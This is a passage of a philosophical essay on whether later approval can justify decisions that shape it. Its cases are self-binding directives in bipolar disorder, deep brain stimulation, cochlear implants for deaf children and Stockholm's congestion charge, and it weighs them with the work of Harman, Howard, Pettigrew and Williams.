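In a *self-binding directive*, a person who is well instructs her doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she refuses at the time. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while they passed the Sirens. It suits bipolar disorder, in which periods of mania or depression alternate with periods of good health. Someone who has emptied her bank account while manic might use one to list the early signs of an episode, the hospital she prefers and the drugs she will accept.

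The directive has an advantage over later thanks because the patient consents before the admission, so the admission can't have caused her consent. Unlike Paul's human wondering whether to become a vampire, she has usually been manic before and knows what it is like and what it does to her life.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. They analysed written answers from 565 people who reported having a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected them. Among those in favour, 89% gave as a main reason that their thinking changes distinctly when they are unwell. Those against raised ethical problems and practical ones, such as whether anyone would follow the document properly.

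Respondents chose to take part, and people who join a bipolar charity's mailing list probably accept their diagnosis more readily than people who don't. Most were also judging the idea in general rather than a particular occasion when staff held them down and injected them. Still, the reason they gave matters more than the percentage. They regard the refusals they would make while manic as a product of the illness, and they recognise the change in themselves because they have been through it repeatedly.

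A manic person may disagree, feeling that she has never seen so clearly and that the cautious woman who signed the directive was timid or depressed. Dworkin suggested that earlier consent prevails if the person explicitly tried to rule out later refusals, as she does in a directive. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher of paternalism, preferred whichever decision the person made most voluntarily.

Chwang thinks both proposals have problems. Suppose a fully rational man asks doctors to end his life if he ever becomes mildly senile, and he later becomes mildly senile but wants to live. It is hard to believe that his earlier instruction entitles anyone to kill him, even though he foresaw the situation precisely. Some philosophers would add that he may no longer be the same person as the man who gave it. Chwang also imagines a creature that happily wears a red hat all its life, except for five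 lucid minutes in which it decides the hat is demeaning and forbids anyone to let it wear the hat again. The creature's greater lucidity in those minutes doesn't obviously give its decision authority over the rest of its life.

Many people with bipolar disorder are in a better position than the creature. They are well for most of their lives, so they sign the directive in their usual state of mind, which is also the clearer one. They return to that state after the episode and have to live with what they did while manic. The case for a directive is weaker for someone who is nearly always ill and signs during a rare good week.

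A real change of mind can trigger even a well-drafted directive. Suppose a woman lists giving away large sums of money as a warning sign. Three years later, she becomes religious and gives a third of her savings to a monastery, while sleeping normally and keeping up with her work. If her doctors enforce the directive, they hold her to her earlier values, which is lock-in. They can reduce the risk by requiring several signs at once and checking whether she can still understand and weigh the decision, but then a doctor's assessment, rather than her earlier consent, determines which of her wishes counts.

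Critics of subsequent consent use the case of Don Juan, who has good reason to think that the women who refuse him won't mind afterwards. If he goes ahead, it is still rape. Chwang replies that consent given beforehand doesn't help Don Juan either if the woman refuses at the time, because in matters as intimate as sex a refusal at the time can outweigh consent at other times. Injecting drugs into someone who is struggling to get away may well be intimate enough for the same rule to apply. If it is, neither later thanks nor an earlier directive can justify the injection by itself. A defender of compulsory treatment then has to argue that illness makes the patient's present refusal count for less, and that argument has to hold whether or not she has signed a directive.

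Earlier consent is also subject to influence. The woman who signs the directive may be well because she is taking drugs that doctors first forced on her, and her family may have made clear that they expect her to sign. One safeguard is to let her revise the directive after each episode, when she has fresh knowledge of how the hospital used it. If she keeps renewing it over several years, her doctors have better evidence than a single signature or thank-you.

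### A choice made with the stimulator off

Doctors can sometimes restore a patient's judgement instead of waiting for it to return. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. He had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps to control movement. Electrical stimulation greatly improved his movement, but it also made him manic. He became grandiose, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts. Mood-stabilising drugs didn't help. Without the stimulation, his mania went away and his judgement returned, but the Parkinson's disease left him bedridden.

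He could now either live in a nursing home without the stimulation, clear-headed but severely disabled, or keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, because they considered him competent to decide then. He chose the stimulation and the hospital.

If they had asked him with the stimulator on, his answer would have been worth very little. Mania often feels wonderful, and a manic man who wants to stay manic may be expressing only the effect of the current. Turning the stimulator off removes that effect, so he gives his approval while the stimulation isn't influencing him. The method depends on the change being reversible. If the effect outlasts its cause, as it may with a social media feed, removing the cause doesn't restore the person's earlier standpoint.

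The off state doesn't control for his illness, because switching off the device brought his Parkinson's symptoms back in full and he had to choose while suffering from them. This had one advantage, since he knew exactly what life without stimulation would be like. But a person in great distress may think of little except relief, and Parkinson's disease itself often causes depression, apathy and difficulty with planning. His doctors could find him competent even if the disease had affected his judgement.

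Even with the current off, he remembered being able to move again, and perhaps the elation too. His wishes in that state may therefore differ from those he would have had if surgeons had never implanted the electrodes.

A heroin user in withdrawal is not high when he says he wants more heroin. His answer still does not count in heroin's favor, because heroin caused the misery he wants it to relieve. The Dutch patient's choice is much more credible, because most of his misery came from a disease he had before the operation. An evaluator who switches off an intervention and asks again needs to know why people feel bad without it.

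His decision also worked as a self-binding directive. While clear-headed, he accepted life in hospital for his later manic self, who might demand to leave. Unlike most people who sign such directives, he could be consulted again in a clear-headed state, because his doctors could restore it by turning off the current. But if he objected while manic, turning off the current would itself be compulsory treatment.

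When a patient thanks her doctors later, the treatment has already affected her, so a bad admission could produce thanks by making her docile or afraid of them. She signs a directive beforehand, when earlier treatment may have influenced her but the coming admission could not have. She could still authorise a bad admission, because she has to agree without knowing how the staff will treat her. The Dutch patient was asked when he was free of the stimulation's immediate effects, though not of his disease or his memories of the device. He could still have approved a harmful device if life without it was so bad that he would have accepted almost anything.

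## The deaf child who would be glad of either choice

The Dutch patient's doctors could turn off the stimulator and ask him what he wanted, because he already had views about his own life. A baby has no such views yet, so parents can try to predict what their child will later think of a decision, but the decision may help form the preferences they are predicting.

Philosophers often illustrate this problem with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve so that profoundly deaf people can perceive sound, especially speech. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, notes that the implants are generally thought to work best if a child receives them before age three, so the parents have to choose. Nine out of ten deaf children have hearing parents, who can't easily imagine growing up deaf.

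### Two arguments of the same form

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines the parents of a deaf baby called Stevie. They would rather not put him through surgery. They also have deaf friends who value their lives and their place in deaf culture, and who don't wish that anyone had cured them as babies. Stevie's parents expect to love the deaf man he would become, so they reason as follows:

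1. If we don't give Stevie the implant, we'll be glad we made that choice.
2. Therefore, we shouldn't give him the implant.

"Glad" here means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, whatever one's mood. Harman thinks this argument is bad, but she had recently used one just like it that seems perfectly sensible. While deciding whether to work on her paper or go to a film, she realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work.

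Harman rejects the view that the parents' later gladness would be a mistake because love had warped their judgement. The parents of a deaf adult can believe, without being confused about the facts, that her life would have gone better with hearing, and still reasonably have no wish that she had become a very different person. In the same way, a woman who had a baby at fourteen can admit that she should have waited and still be glad that her child exists.

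Harman instead blames a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should now have any reasonable preference that you reasonably expect to have later, if you will then be no worse informed and no worse at judging. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth doesn't change, so you can treat your future self as an expert if that self is at least as well informed as you are now. But what is reasonable to prefer can change without anyone learning anything, because people come to love someone new. Stevie's parents may one day love a deaf man of twenty as he is. They don't love that man yet, so they don't yet have the reason that would make their later preference reasonable.

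Harman will be glad she worked on the paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is a sign that she should work. Stevie's parents would be glad because they loved him, and they would love him whether or not they had chosen well, so their gladness is not independent evidence that they did. Harman holds that "I'll be glad I did it" is normally a good reason to believe that you should do something, but not if you can see that the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, love, or being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have been.

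Harman also believes that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear. Howard disagrees, and thinks Stevie's parents may be right to refuse the implant even though their argument is bad. Her view is compatible with Harman's diagnosis of the argument, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### What gladness on both sides can show

Howard improves the argument by asking whether Stevie, rather than his parents, will be glad. She finds that whether his parents refuse the implant or agree to it, he will probably be glad of their decision, and reasonably so.

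If his gladness were enough to make a choice right, his parents would be obliged both to give him the implant and to withhold it. If his gladness is only evidence that a choice is right, the evidence for each choice cancels out. Suppose 90% of deaf adults without implants are glad their parents refused, and 90% of adults who received implants as babies are glad their parents agreed. Parents who meet only one of these groups will hear an equally impressive case for refusing or for the operation, depending on which group they meet.

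A difference between the two approval rates wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely support her family. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary has the baby, she will be passionately glad, because she will find the thought of that child not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad to have been prudent. She would make the wrong decision if she chose the option that would make her gladder. A higher approval rate among one group of adults could likewise reflect how strongly their way of life attaches people to it.

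Howard proposes looking for a different pattern, in which someone would reasonably be glad of an action and would reasonably regret its omission. This pattern is a good enough reason to sing on karaoke night, for example. The regret is the more valuable evidence because it would come from someone who had not undergone the action. Stevie could not give a judgment unaffected by his parents' decision, because growing up deaf would shape him as thoroughly as growing up with an implant.

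His parents could still choose wrongly. Harman's fourteen-year-old would be glad whether she had a baby now or waited, but she should still wait. Stevie's parents need to consider other things, such as the risks of surgery and whether he will have full use of a language from an early age. People disagree about what counts as success. Howard notes that medical researchers often measure fluency in speech, while deaf advocates ask whether the child acquires language at all, spoken or signed. But parents can at least check a child's progress in language without asking whether he is glad of their decision.

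### Why people affirm what made them

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace gives a fuller account of this kind of gladness in *The View from Here* (2013). One of his main examples is also a teenage mother. In *Replies*, he contrasts two extreme attitudes to the past. *All-in regret* is wishing, all things considered, that something had not happened, and *unconditional affirmation* is being glad without reservation that it did.

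The mother loves her daughter and affirms her existence unconditionally. The daughter could not have existed if her mother had not conceived when she did. According to Wallace, the mother's attachment therefore commits her to affirming her decision to conceive then, so she can't regret it on balance. Yet the decision was unjustified when she made it, and her love for her daughter doesn't justify it in retrospect.

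Wallace calls this spread from the thing we love to its causes the *affirmation dynamic*. *Can We Intend the Past*, an article on his book, describes it as something like a willingness to bring about whatever was necessary for the loved thing to exist, including wrongs that nobody should be willing to commit. Someone whose grandparents met as refugees might, by affirming her own life, be committed to affirming the war they fled. Love may not commit people to quite so much, but if even part of this is right, people's affirmation of the causes of their lives is very weak evidence that those causes were good.

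The life a deaf woman is attached to may include her first language, her husband and most of her friends. She might have had none of them if her parents had chosen an implant, so she affirms their decision against it. A woman who grew up with an implant can affirm the opposite decision for the same reason.

Wallace allows people to take different attitudes to different parts of an event, as when someone regrets a natural disaster but affirms the courage of the rescuers. Similarly, the deaf woman may affirm her deafness but bitterly regret that her school had no teacher who could sign. Her regret about the school is more useful to new parents than her affirmation of her deafness, because a better school would not have made her someone she couldn't recognize as herself, and she has no attachment to the bad school that would lead her to defend it.

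### Sour grapes on either side

A sceptic may suspect that the child's gladness comes from what Elster calls sour grapes rather than from love. A person forms an *adaptive preference* of this kind when she has fewer options and, without realising it, comes to prefer what is within reach. Her contentment then looks just like that of someone who has resigned herself to a bad situation.

Howard takes a plausible example from the journalist A. J. Liebling's story about the Fratellini family of clowns. An old clown fondly recalled that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he seemed puzzled that people now disapproved of such things. Howard argues that even a father who thinks clowning is the best profession in the world should distrust his son's future thanks. The father is deliberately closing off most other careers, so he can't tell whether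 his son will love clowning or only make the best of it.

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to explaining a deaf person's satisfaction in the same way. People who give this explanation assume that deafness is worse than hearing and conclude that a deaf person who says otherwise must be mistaken. They then use this disputed assumption to dismiss the testimony of the people who know most about being deaf. The philosopher Jessica Begon describes the wider worry that calling such preferences adaptive casts doubt on people's rationality and further excludes marginalised groups.

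Someone can accept the objection without approving of every decision to leave a child deaf. In a separate article, *Disability, Minority and Difference*, Barnes (2009) denies that her view of disability makes it permissible to cause a disability or withhold medical treatment for one.

Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably reject the comparison with the clown. His mother can hold that a deaf child who learns sign language may pursue as wide a range of worthwhile lives as a child with an implant, and that many of the obstacles he meets will come from how other people treat deafness. Howard acknowledges that this version of the argument is simplified. It also settles less than Howard suggests, because much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether deafness reduces a child's options.

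But the suspicion of sour grapes applies in both directions. A woman who grew up with an implant and never learned to sign may say that she has missed nothing. She too has lost something that is now hard to recover, a childhood in deaf culture, and she too may have decided that it wasn't worth having. Offering the deaf woman an implant now would not test her for sour grapes, because an implant at thirty would not give her the childhood that one at two would have given her. Her refusal would therefore show little about what her parents should have done.

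A fair test has to include testimony from both deaf and hearing people and discount it equally. If researchers attribute deaf people's satisfaction to adaptation, they need to explain why hearing people's satisfaction with hearing has a better source. They shouldn't treat a deaf person's complaints as clear-sighted and her contentment as self-deception unless they have separate evidence for the difference. They should also distinguish what someone says about her own life, on which she is the best authority, from her opinion of a life she has never lived. People who lost their hearing as adults have experienced both conditions, but not a deaf childhood, so they can't settle the comparison either.

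Harman suggests a way to discount such testimony. She thinks the deaf woman's preference for her own life is entirely reasonable but does not show that deafness is as good as hearing. Likewise, a hearing person's preference for hearing is reasonable but does not show that hearing is better. Harman therefore needs other support for her own view that deafness is worse, and she points to the possibilities that deafness closes off.

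Begon also argues that a preference may be an unreliable guide to what a person is owed, even if it isn't irrational. A deaf patient who has grown used to managing without an interpreter may be content, but the hospital still owes her one.

### Weighing the self that the choice creates

Growing up with or without hearing is what L. A. Paul calls a *transformative experience*: it teaches a person something she could learn in no other way and changes what she cares about. In ordinary decision theory, people put a value on each possible outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability and choose the option with the highest total. Before a transformative experience, they can't work out an outcome's value by imagining it, and they don't know whether to judge it by what they care about now or by what they will care about afterwards.

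Howard answers the first difficulty by arguing that parents don't need to imagine being deaf, since they can ask deaf people. But deaf people speak from the values they acquired, so their testimony doesn't remove the second difficulty.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published the following year, proposes using everyone's values at once, where "everyone" means the same person at different times. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self is the chief executive and must decide on behalf of all of them. She does so by taking a weighted average:

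value of an option = (past weight × past self's value) + (present weight × present self's value) + (future weight × future self's value)

The formula counts how much the future self created by an option would value the life she would actually have. How she would rank that life against the one she missed doesn't affect the result. Pettigrew illustrates why with two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and you get the chocolate. You would prefer chocolate either way, but the first menu is obviously better.

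Suppose a woman of 35 is deciding whether to adopt a child. She disliked the idea at 25 and is lukewarm about it now. If she adopts, she will love being a parent at 45. If she doesn't, her values will stay as they are.

| | Value of adopting | Value of staying child-free |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 10 | 60 |
| Present self | 40 | 60 |
| Future self whom that choice creates | 90 | 60 |

Staying child-free scores 60 whatever the weights. If the past self's weight is fixed at 0.2, the score for adopting depends on how she divides the remaining 0.8.

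| Weight of present self | Weight of future self | Score for adopting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 44 | Stay child-free |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 54 | Stay child-free |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 64 | Adopt |

The two options tie when the future self has a weight of 0.52. Each person's values stay the same in every row of this table, so the answer is determined by the weight she gives to a future self who doesn't exist yet.

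Pettigrew sets some limits on these weights. The person deciding normally has to give every self some weight, though she may ignore one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly, and she may give less to a future self whose values seem alien to her. Within these limits, reasonable people could set the future weight in this example on either side of 0.52.

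How strongly the future self values parenthood matters as much as the weight she is given. If parenthood would make her value it at 190 instead of 90, a weight of about 0.17 would be enough to favour adoption. An intervention can therefore be favoured because it produces someone intensely pleased with it, even if her earlier selves would have objected. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, accepts a result of this kind. In his example, someone values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. Even with three-quarters of the weight on his present self, adoption scores 38 against 12, and Pettigrew says the government may "nudge" him towards it by changing how it presents the choice. Giving less weight to selves who are very different from the present one offers some protection against this, but it also counts against education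 and recovery from addiction, which can change people just as much.

The method also compares how strongly different selves value their lives, a kind of comparison that Dixit and Norman refused to make between a buyer's old and new tastes. Pettigrew imagines a second would-be parent who slightly prefers to adopt. Beforehand, he values adopting at 128 and not adopting at 120. Afterwards, he would still prefer adopting, but would value the two options at only 12 and 8. Nudging him would pass the agreement test, since he favours adoption at both times, but Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong because parenthood would leave him with a life he hardly values.

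Counting a lower score against a choice seems right if the child would be miserable. But his score might also fall because his standards had risen. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the novel no longer met them. If lower scores always count against a choice, they will count against some experiences that make people better judges.

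Pettigrew agrees with Harman that reasoning from future gladness can mislead, but he thinks it is always mistaken, even about how to spend an evening. In his version of the pregnancy case, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of cancer around age forty, and she can avoid the risk by waiting three months. She would love either child equally, so her present preference for waiting breaks the tie.

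Stevie's present self cannot do the same, because he is too young to have a view. His parents can consider only the two men he might become, and they have to judge whether the deaf man would value his life more or less than the man with the implant would value his. This brings them back to the question on which Harman and Howard disagree.

Parents who rely on their child's later gladness are relying on preferences that their decision will shape, whichever way they decide. A bad decision can easily pass this test, as it did with the clown's father. Pettigrew's weighting also counts the preferences of past and present selves whom the decision hasn't affected, when there are any, but a bad option could still be ranked highest if it made the future self pleased enough with it.

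## Stockholm's congestion charge and acceptance produced by power

Governments also make decisions that shape what people later think of those decisions. Unlike Stevie, citizens already have opinions, and they can campaign, vote and demand repeal. Stockholm's congestion charge, a fee for driving into or out of the inner city on weekdays, is unusually well documented because researchers surveyed residents before it began, during a trial and for years afterwards.

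### From a third in favour to two-thirds

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls in the next term. But the party needed the Green Party's support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in return. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, describes the anger that followed. Of the newspaper articles on the subject, 39% were negative and 3% positive. Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win, but politicians scheduled it for after the trial.

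The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed the inner-city boundary. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30–50%. The city then switched off the charge, and TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* reports that traffic had almost returned to its old level by the September vote.

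Eliasson brings together six surveys that asked people how they would vote. The figures leave out those who said they didn't know.

| When | State of the charge | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| September 2006 (referendum) | Switched off | 53% of valid votes |
| December 2007 | In force again for four months | 65% |
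| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was usually about three percentage points higher than in the wider county, so differences in sampling explain little of the rise.

On the day of the referendum, voters also elected the centre-right Alliance, which had campaigned against the charge (ACCESS Magazine, 2016). The new government kept its promise to respect the result and brought the charge back in August 2007. According to Börjesson's *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (2017), the Greens were the only party in Stockholm to favour the charge in 2006, but by 2007 every party did.

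Edinburgh held its referendum before introducing a charge, and Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* notes that a clear majority rejected it. Stockholm would probably have done the same in 2005. Börjesson therefore advises other cities to avoid a referendum just before a charge begins and, ideally, to run a trial. Following this advice could let people vote on something they understand, or it could delay the vote until the policy has produced its own approval. The second possibility troubles Eliasson, who asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to override public opinion because voters will be pleased afterwards, and says his findings can't answer the question.

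### Why residents changed their minds

Eliasson rejected the usual explanation, that residents saw the benefits and realised they had been wrong, after comparing people's support for the charge with their beliefs about its effect on congestion. Belief in its benefits rose a little in 2006, stayed level in 2007, and by 2010 and 2011 had fallen back to roughly where it was in 2004, but support stayed at about two-thirds. Support had also risen among people with every kind of belief about the charge. It went from a low of 35% to a peak of 77% among those who thought the charge had some benefits, and more than tripled among those who thought it had no effect. TransportXtra calls Eliasson the scheme's architect, so he had some reason to prefer the usual, more flattering explanation, which makes his rejection of it more credible.

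In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, Börjesson describes a feedback loop in which liking the charge makes people more inclined to believe that it works. Even the small rise in that belief in 2006 may therefore be partly a result of growing support.

Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. Support rose among people without cars, and it rose from 15% to 53% among the drivers who paid most often. Some people may have been relieved that the trains weren't overcrowded and the technology worked, but Eliasson doubts that relief could produce such a large and lasting rise in every group.

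Another possible cause is status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place, which may also have changed the minds of Ljubljana's residents. It can arise when people weigh losses more heavily than gains, as the appliance buyer did. Suppose the charge costs a driver €2 and saves her time that she values at €1.50, and she counts losses double. Before the charge begins, she values it at 1.50 − 4, or −€2.50, and opposes it. Once it is in force, repeal would save her €2 but take away the faster journey, so she values repeal at 2 − 3, or −€1, and opposes that too, although she has learned nothing in the meantime.

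Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, looked for this effect in Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in January 2013. They used a two-wave postal survey to separate the possible causes of the improvement in attitudes there, and concluded that status quo bias was the main one. None of the improvement came from benefits larger than people had expected.

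Status quo bias may not fully explain the result of Stockholm's referendum. By September 2006 the roads had been free again for about seven weeks, yet the share of yes votes was the same as the level of support in the April survey. Either seven weeks was too short for residents to get used to free roads, or some of their support had another source.

Eliasson's preferred explanation is that people came to associate the charge with different issues. People seldom have a settled attitude to a new policy, so they borrow one from an issue that seems similar. Before the trial, opponents associated the charge with taxes, restrictions on drivers and a broken promise, while supporters associated it with the environment. After the referendum, the centre-right parties adopted the charge and committed the revenue to a motorway bypass. It then looked less like an attack on drivers and more like an ordinary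 way to manage traffic and pay for roads. This would help explain why support rose by 12 points between 2006 and 2007 while beliefs about the charge's effects stayed the same. But Eliasson admits his account is partly speculative.

### The critical theory principle

The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle for deciding when people's acceptance of power counts in its favour. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) begins with what he calls the first political question, which is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. A ruler who keeps order by terrorising people hasn't answered it, since escaping terror was the point of having a state. If a state claims that people would be wrong to resist it, it owes each of them a justification beyond its ability to force them. Williams calls this the *Basic Legitimation Demand*. The Spartans did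 not try to meet it for the Helots, a subject people whom they openly treated as enemies.

A state might try to meet the demand by training its subjects to accept whatever it tells them. Williams rules this out with the *critical theory principle*, under which acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power that the justification is supposed to support. This is a process test, since it concerns how people came to accept the power. Williams thinks the principle is sound, but admits that it is hard to decide what "produced by" means.

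He applies it by asking whether people would still accept their rulers if those people were not subject to force (Newey 2019, *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*).

Williams described a slightly different exercise in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which Aytac (2022) discusses in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. In this exercise, disadvantaged people believe their society is just because their instructors taught them so, and they trust the instructors because of the position society gives them. They then ask whether they can independently assess the instructors' authority. If a person discovers that she accepts a claim only because somebody's power made her, she no longer has a reason to accept it.

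Newey's version considers what people would think without the power. The exercise in *Truth and Truthfulness* can leave the power in place, but it considers whether people would still agree after being told how the power has affected them.

### Which approval would count in Stockholm

Williams was writing about the authority of states rather than road tolls, so Stockholm is only an illustration here. The charge is legally a tax, which drivers must pay whether or not they agree with it. The principle would discount residents' acceptance if the power to impose the tax had also produced it.

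A resident might support the charge because she saw the queues shrink. The charge shortened the queues, so in one sense the state's power produced her approval. But she would not have seen them shrink if the charge had failed, and she can check her impression against traffic counts, so learning how she came to support the charge would give her no reason to stop.

Eliasson cites a study by Schade and Baum which found that people view road pricing more favourably when they think it is inevitable. The principle would discount support that came from such resignation, because a determined government can make a useless charge look just as inevitable as a good one.

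Status quo bias has a similar effect without anyone intending it, because a charge only has to stay in place for people to get used to it. However, the driver who counts losses double may have no reason to return to her earlier opinion when she learns about the bias. The same bias made her oppose the charge at first, so neither opinion is good evidence about the charge.

The bypass is harder to classify. Once the government had committed the charge's revenue to building it, a driver who wanted the new road had a real reason to oppose repeal, and nobody needed to manipulate her. But a charge that did nothing about congestion could also have paid for a road, so her support isn't evidence that the charge reduces congestion.

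Asking residents to reflect on how they came to support the charge may not help much, because many don't remember changing their minds. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive that year. In 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006, although the share who intended to vote yes had risen by 19 percentage points. An evaluator would have to show people the earlier surveys before asking whether they still agreed.

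### A vote that could end the charge

Resignation is an unlikely explanation for the referendum result itself. The trial had an end date, and the charge was off when people voted. All the national parties had promised to respect the outcome, so residents could reasonably expect a no vote to keep it off. Williams argues that free speech matters in the first instance because citizens need to know whether the state is meeting the demand for justification. In Stockholm, newspapers and opposition parties, which the government didn't control, had been attacking the charge for years. Status quo bias could still have affected the vote, because it doesn't depend on threats or censorship.

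Gothenburg's referendum shows that people can pay a congestion charge for some time and still reject it. In September 2014, after more than a year and a half of paying, 57% voted against the charge. It had reduced traffic by only 12%, journey times had improved over a smaller area than in Stockholm, and most commuters depended on their cars. If a less useful charge won less approval, that is some reason to treat approval as evidence of quality, but a weak one, because two cities can differ in many ways that affect a vote.

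Gothenburg kept its charge after residents voted against it. Any later rise in support would have been open to suspicion, because residents had learned that their vote didn't remove the charge. But *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) found that support there was falling, while support in Stockholm was still rising. Börjesson's presentation from the same year, however, says that support in Stockholm fell after the city raised the peak charge to €3.50 in 2016.

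The Basic Legitimation Demand requires a justification for every person over whom the state claims authority, and many people who paid the charge had no binding vote on it. Some surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, which had no legal force. If their votes are added to the city's, a majority opposed the charge. Eliasson objects that the combined total is badly skewed because referendums took place only in municipalities with centre-right majorities where polls showed opposition to the charge. He adds that inner-city residents paid more on average than people outside the inner city and saved less travel time. This answers the suspicion that the city voted to make outsiders pay, but those outsiders still had no binding vote.

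### Schools and imaginary histories

Newey objects that the counterfactual question has no clear answer. Suppose a woman supports her government because it indoctrinated her as a child. In some imaginable histories without the indoctrination she rejects the government, and in others she supports it anyway. The principle doesn't specify which of these histories to use.

The problem is worse with milder influences. Schools teach habits of obedience through their routine, and the state decides much of what they teach. If that is enough to discredit people's acceptance, the principle may condemn every state that educates its citizens. Yet schools also teach Boyle's law, perhaps to unwilling pupils, and nobody thinks being taught it that way makes it wrong to believe it.

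Boyle's law is an easier case because a pupil can test it with a syringe and a pressure gauge. She has no instrument for testing whether a government is just, but she can read its critics, compare it with other governments and see how it treats people who disobey. A defender of Williams can therefore accept that all states educate their citizens and ask whether that education leaves them able to find fault with the state.

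The defender can also point out that, in *Truth and Truthfulness*, a belief loses its support only if power is the *sole* reason for it. Beliefs taught in ordinary schooling therefore keep their support, but so do many others, since most people can give some other reason for accepting their government. Someone then has to judge how much of their acceptance rests on that reason, and Newey expects people to judge this according to their existing politics.

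The choice of history matters in Stockholm too. One alternative is a Stockholm that never had a charge, and surveys in Helsinki and Lyon give a rough idea of what its residents would think. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) reports that attitudes in the three cities were similar before Stockholm introduced its charge. Afterwards, support was much higher in Stockholm, even after controlling for other influences. On this comparison, most Stockholm residents would probably have rejected the charge if nobody had imposed it. But people in Helsinki and Lyon have not lived with a charge in their own city, so the comparison excludes both what Stockholm's residents learned from theirs and any bias they acquired.

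Another alternative is a Stockholm that has tried the charge and no longer has it. That is close to the situation in September 2006, when 53% voted in favour. The two comparisons lead to opposite verdicts, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

### Influence without domination

Aytac objects that the principle tests how people formed their beliefs, while Williams needs a test of whether the state dominates them. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against a group of outsiders. The discrimination gives everyone else, the insiders, a strong sense of belonging with the ruler, and they accept the ruler's authority out of loyalty. The ruler's power produced their acceptance, so the principle discounts it and classes them as dominated. But the ruler coerced the outsiders, not the insiders. The insiders are biased, and the ruler may sincerely share their bias.

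Aytac compares them to a citizen who feels safer after a police officer arrests an aggressor, and then becomes careless about other dangers. The officer's power has given her a false belief without coercing her. He would therefore discount acceptance only if the power alone produced it *and* someone exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it.

The change makes sense for finding out whom a state dominates, but it is less useful for deciding whether approval is evidence of a good policy. Stockholm residents without cars never paid the charge, so on Aytac's version their approval would arguably count even if it came entirely from habit. But approval from habit is no better as evidence when it comes from people who don't pay. The insiders' loyalty likewise is not evidence of whether the ruler governs well, least of all for the outsiders. The original principle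 has an advantage here because it takes into account how people formed their beliefs.

### Judging the system by the objections it invites

The political theorist Lisa Disch points out that politicians help to create the opinions they represent. Many voters have no view on a policy until a party takes it up, much as Eliasson describes, so it makes little sense to judge representatives by how faithfully they follow wishes voters formed on their own. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she proposes judging the political system as a whole by how much it encourages people to object to what representatives do and say on their behalf.

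By this standard, Stockholm did better in 2006, when barely half the voters supported the charge, than in 2011, when two-thirds of residents did. In 2006 the opposition was well organised and had a scheduled vote it could win. By 2012, according to Eliasson, no party opposed the charge, and neither did the campaign groups that had once opposed it most loudly. They may have had little left to complain about, but a resident who still disliked the charge had no party to vote for that opposed it, and the agreement among politicians was part of the reason support was so high.

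Gothenburg shows that inviting objections isn't enough. All its established parties supported the congestion charge in 2012. Opponents still forced a referendum and won it, but the authorities kept the charge.

Williams's principle is to ask the people who live under a power whether they approve of it, and to discount any approval that the power itself has produced. By the time Stockholm voted on the congestion charge, the trial had already influenced many voters' opinions of it. A useless charge could still have passed if enough people had grown used to it, but opponents would have been free to publicise the unchanged traffic, and a no vote would have ended the charge.

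## Three ways of coming to love jazz

Williams's principle discounts acceptance that coercive power has produced, but friends, teachers and recommender systems change what people want without coercing anyone. In her posts on value change, Nora Ammann proposes a process test that covers these influences too, and illustrates it with three people who come to love jazz.

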